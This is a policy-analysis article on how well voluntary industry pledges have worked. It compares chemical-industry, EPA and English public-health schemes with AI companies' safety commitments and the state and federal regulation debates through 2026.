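In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but did not specify how much companies had to cut pollution. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

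In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested the programme with data that factories had to report by law. They covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each factory's releases with the level expected for its size and type of production.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than other companies, and in some tests they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that the programme did not make its members improve faster. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier.

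The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period, and companies outside the programme did at least as well as members. An observer who looked only at members might therefore have given the programme too much credit for their falling pollution.

#### The 33/50 Program

In February 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began asking companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, accounting for more than 60% of the 1988 releases. They could drop out without penalty, and the EPA offered little beyond publicity, certificates and technical advice. It reported reaching the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

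In *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* (*Resources*, 1994), the economists Seema Arora and Timothy Cason argue that the programme deserved some credit. From 1988 to 1990, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 16%, while releases of other reportable chemicals fell by 24%. From 1990 to 1991, when the programme began, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 21% and the others by 8%. In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), Khanna and Damon studied the chemical industry and accounted for companies choosing whether to join. They found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993. Joining also reduced companies' current return on investment, which suggests that the promise was costly, but it raised their expected long-run profitability.

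The EPA's total still exaggerates the programme's effect. A review by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 40% of the reductions the EPA counted had happened before the programme existed, and that 25% came from companies that had not joined (cited in Brouhle and colleagues).

Later studies disagree on whether commitments under the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program led factories to cut their releases. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) examined 2,034 factories belonging to 197 companies that had all joined the program. Factories that had also made their own commitment to the EPA did not cut their releases more than the rest. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) also compared individual factories and found that participants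 cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants.

The studies may be measuring different things. If joining leads a company to cut pollution at all its factories, Vidovic and Khanna's comparison will show no difference between factories with and without commitments. The evidence therefore supports some effect, but a much smaller one than the headline figure.

#### Metal finishers

The EPA's Strategic Goals Program, launched in 1998 for companies that plate and coat metal, had better conditions for success. Companies promised to meet seven goals by 2002, such as a 50% cut in the metals they released to air and water. The programme gave them a baseline, annual surveys and free technical help. The EPA had also proposed strict new limits on their wastewater in 1995, so the threat of regulation was credible.

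Brouhle and colleagues found no robust evidence that joining the voluntary program had a significant effect on emissions. Companies facing a stronger threat of regulation did cut their emissions more, whether or not they had joined. The threat may have reduced emissions, but the program apparently had no additional effect.

When the EPA signed the final rule in 2003, it exempted the industry, and the industry's trade association called this "the achievement of a generation". Nobody has shown that the voluntary programme won the exemption. But companies avoided the rule whether or not they had joined the programme, and that kind of benefit encourages free-riding.

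#### England's Public Health Responsibility Deal

In March 2011 the British Department of Health launched a scheme that closely resembles the AI convenings, inviting companies and other organisations to sign pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, promised "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". By April 2015, 781 organisations had signed.

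Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, examined six of the food pledges. Pairs of researchers independently read organisations' plans and judged whether each organisation would have taken the same action anyway. They judged that 37% of the actions were clearly already under way and another 37% possibly were. The researchers took the plans at face value, which probably made the scheme look better than it was, but their estimate is still a judgement about what companies would have done without the scheme, not a measurement.

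*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) reports that the scheme may have prompted 26% of the actions on food, 15% on physical activity, 11% on alcohol and 7% on health at work. Sixteen of the 21 members of the group that oversaw it were senior industry representatives. Six health organisations withdrew from the alcohol group before the launch because they thought it put industry's interests first. Companies then tended to choose pledges to inform customers. The food pledges left out the measures with the best evidence, such as pricing policies and limits on marketing.

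Salt intake allows a rough comparison between the Responsibility Deal and an earlier voluntary scheme. Before 2011 the Food Standards Agency, an independent government body, set salt targets for 85 categories of food and monitored progress, while ministers repeatedly threatened to legislate if companies did not comply. Men's average salt intake fell by about 0.20 grams a day each year from 2003 to 2010. After the Responsibility Deal let companies help set later targets, the yearly fall slowed to about 0.11 grams. The Deal may not be responsible for the whole slowdown, because surveys measured intake only twice after the change and companies may already have made the easiest cuts. Still, the scheme with independent targets and a credible threat of legislation had the better record.

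### What carries over to AI

The older programmes show that a high compliance rate is weak evidence that a pledge has worked. Companies in England filled their plans with things they were already doing, and some of the credit AI companies earned for the 2023 commitments was also for earlier work. The companies that join may also differ from those that do not, in either direction. Responsible Care attracted heavier polluters, while the White House began in 2023 with companies that were already writing safety reports.

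Researchers could test Responsible Care and the 33/50 Program because a 1986 law made factories report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they had joined either programme. The main difference with AI is that no such record exists, so Wang and colleagues, who scored the 2023 commitments, had to rely on what companies chose to publish. Vidovic and Khanna cite evidence that companies' voluntary reports of cuts in greenhouse gases were biased, and there is little reason to expect AI companies to be more candid. Compulsory disclosure could therefore make voluntary promises more useful. Arora and Cason argued similarly in 1994 that voluntary programmes work better alongside regulation if the public can track companies' progress.

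The small number of leading AI developers should make them more likely to keep their pledges. In the example, each of the six companies bears a sixth of the cost of any law its breach provokes. If 150 equal companies shared the same total cost, each would bear only $24 million, and the expected loss from a breach would fall from $33 million to about $16 million. Developers such as OpenAI and Google are also well known, so they have more reputation to lose than a little-known metal finisher.

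Competition makes pledges harder to keep. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which had a reputation for success. Few companies were involved, and regulation limited competition between them. The institute could also report its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, which ordered one plant to shut down after such a report. AI developers are also few, but they don't have the same limits on competition. An AI company that pauses may lose customers for good, which doesn't usually happen to a nuclear plant that closes for repairs.

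The kind of harm also differs. Factories release chemicals every year, so a company that breaks its promise leaves evidence. An AI company could neglect a safeguard for years without visible effect and then have a single disastrous incident. The incentive to prevent that incident is also too weak, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If an accident would cause $1 trillion in damage and the company is worth $100 billion, its owners have no financial reason to consider the other $900 billion in damage.

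Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives Andrew King's later view that successful programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, check compliance clearly and impartially (often through third parties), and have a forum for changing the rules. The 2026 accord provides a forum through regular meetings on standards, and it uses third-party auditors, but each company chooses its own. Whether there is a credible threat of regulation depends on politics, which is the subject of a wider dispute about pledges.

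### The claim that pledges prepare the way for law

Some defenders of the 2023 commitments told Transformer that they saw them as prototypes for later rules. The table lists some promises alongside the binding rules that followed.

| Promise | Later binding rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: test models and share information on risks with government | President Biden's October 2023 order made developers report test results on the largest models | Repealed in January 2025 |
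| 2023: protect model weights | The same order made those developers report how they protected the weights | Repealed in January 2025 |
| 2023: report publicly on new models | California's SB 53 requires a report on each new frontier model | In force |
| Seoul, 2024: publish a safety framework and follow it | SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | In force in California, and from January 2027 in New York |
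| Seoul, 2024: abandon a model if its risks exceed the company's limits | No equivalent in SB 53 | Voluntary, and weakened by several companies |

#### The October 2023 order

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, 101 days after the first seven companies made their commitments. Unlike most executive orders, it could impose requirements on companies, because it used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including how they protected it from theft and what they found in red-teaming.

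The order clearly resembles the commitments but may not have resulted from them, because the White House was already drafting it when the companies signed in July. The pledges probably helped officials decide what to ask for, and they made it harder for the companies to object to reporting on work they had publicly promised to do.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule for regular reporting that it had proposed in September 2024. The voluntary commitments outlasted the binding order, but the new administration did not want to build on them. A statute would have been harder to remove, because Congress would have had to repeal it.

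Part of the order survived elsewhere. SB 53 and the law in South Korea both use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

#### From Seoul to the statehouses

The link between the Seoul frameworks and SB 53 is better documented. In the law's opening findings, California's legislators wrote that major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice. They wrote that reporting had to be mandatory because not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public. The pledge had shown that the duty was practical, and companies' uneven compliance gave legislators a reason to impose it.

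SB 53 also had other causes. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers, and Senator Wiener drew on it when he expanded SB 53. Legislators might have required frameworks even without the Seoul commitments, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before or around the time of the summit.

The laws also included the promises that were cheaper to keep. SB 53 requires frameworks, which the leading companies had already written, but leaves out the Seoul promise to abandon a dangerous model. Pledges may therefore make a law easier to pass while encouraging legislators to require only what companies already do. When a safeguard is expensive, existing practice is a poor guide to what the law should require.

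### The claim that pledges replace law

Critics argue that companies make promises to persuade people that a law is unnecessary. The best direct evidence comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, a study in the *American Political Science Review* that used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

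The 2026 accord nearly meets that condition, since most of the leading American developers signed it. But people's answers in an experiment about pollution may not predict what they will do after AI agents have broken into real companies. The study also describes limits to the strategy.

#### Did the accord stop a federal law?

The timing fits the critics' account. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reported that calls for tighter controls were growing when Trump signed. Trump opposed federal legislation. Basu summed up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Zuckerberg, who drafted the text, had helped stop a planned order on AI oversight in May.

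But Congress was already at an impasse, and no law was close to passing that the accord could have stopped. At most, the accord gave Trump and his allies in Congress an answer, in the autumn of 2026, to people who wanted action before the midterm elections.

Officials outside the White House did not treat the accord as settling the matter. The Federal Trade Commission continued its investigation, and California sued OpenAI within two months of the signing. If the accord was meant to prevent regulation everywhere, it has so far failed.

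The industry is also divided. Maxwell and colleagues' theory is easiest to apply when companies share an interest in avoiding a law, but Anthropic signed the accord and Amodei then called for compulsory testing and audits. A company that wanted the accord to replace a law would have little reason to do that. Anthropic may also have a commercial motive, since a company that already pays for testing would benefit if its rivals had to pay too, but regulation that helps its business could still make the public safer.

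#### Attempts to override state laws

A national pledge could do more harm if it became an excuse to remove existing laws. Republicans tried to limit state AI laws well before the accord. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 to 1 on 1 July. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his advisers to draft a proposal for a single national standard.

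These attempts came before the accord, so it cannot have caused them. The accord also cannot override SB 53, because only federal law can override a state law, and the accord is not law. But a member of Congress who wants to override state laws can now claim that the leading companies have already accepted national safety standards. That argument would be misleading if Congress gave the accord no legal force, because the public would lose legally enforceable duties and be left with voluntary promises.

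### Tests of both claims in 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. LaCasse reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both set out how they think AI should be regulated, and that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates followed with an open letter to Congress in early December. Gates wrote that AI needs to be the "highest priority" and proposed a seven-point plan that includes human oversight, protection for children, safety disclosures and a separate AI regulator to enforce rules on major developers.

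None of these proposals is law, and any bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. If Congress passes a law that builds on the accord's controls and audits, supporters of pledges will have a good example of one that helped bring about legislation. If opponents defeat a bill by arguing that companies already police themselves, critics will have an example of a pledge that delayed it. A single bill could also support both views. For example, Congress could make the accord's audits compulsory, let each company choose its auditor, and override state laws on frontier AI. Developers would then face a new federal duty, but California's attorney general could lose the power to enforce a company's safety framework.

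The most useful details to watch are therefore who appoints the auditor and what happens after a bad report. A statute that copied the accord on both points would add little beyond a duty to hire an auditor. If a regulator chose the auditor instead, the law would go well beyond what the companies agreed to in September.

Senators have also begun taking their concerns to the executive branch. In November Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, the chair of the Super Intelligence Force. According to LaCasse, they asked the White House to speed up defensive AI tools and set strong security standards for autonomous agents. Legislators often write to officials while preparing bills, so one letter does not show that they have left the issue to the executive branch. It would be more worrying if Congress were still writing letters in a year.

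Britain offers a different test of whether pledges delay law, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee called for in September. On 30 November he called for countries to cooperate on AI and warned that AI tools could escape human control. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" of principles covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

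There is a reasonable case for agreeing on international principles before passing national laws. A British law would reach only companies that operate in Britain, and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. If the largest economies do this, their laws are more likely to be compatible, and a company will have less to gain by moving to another country.

Britain's history is a reason for doubt. It hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law. California and the EU legislated without waiting for an international agreement, and the main developers still operate in both places.

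The Compact could also weaken the pressure on companies while governments negotiate it. If developers believe that no British bill will come until after the G20 summit in November 2027, they will see less risk that breaking a promise in the meantime will provoke one. The government could reduce that problem by publishing a draft bill during the negotiations and setting a date to introduce it whether or not the G20 agrees.
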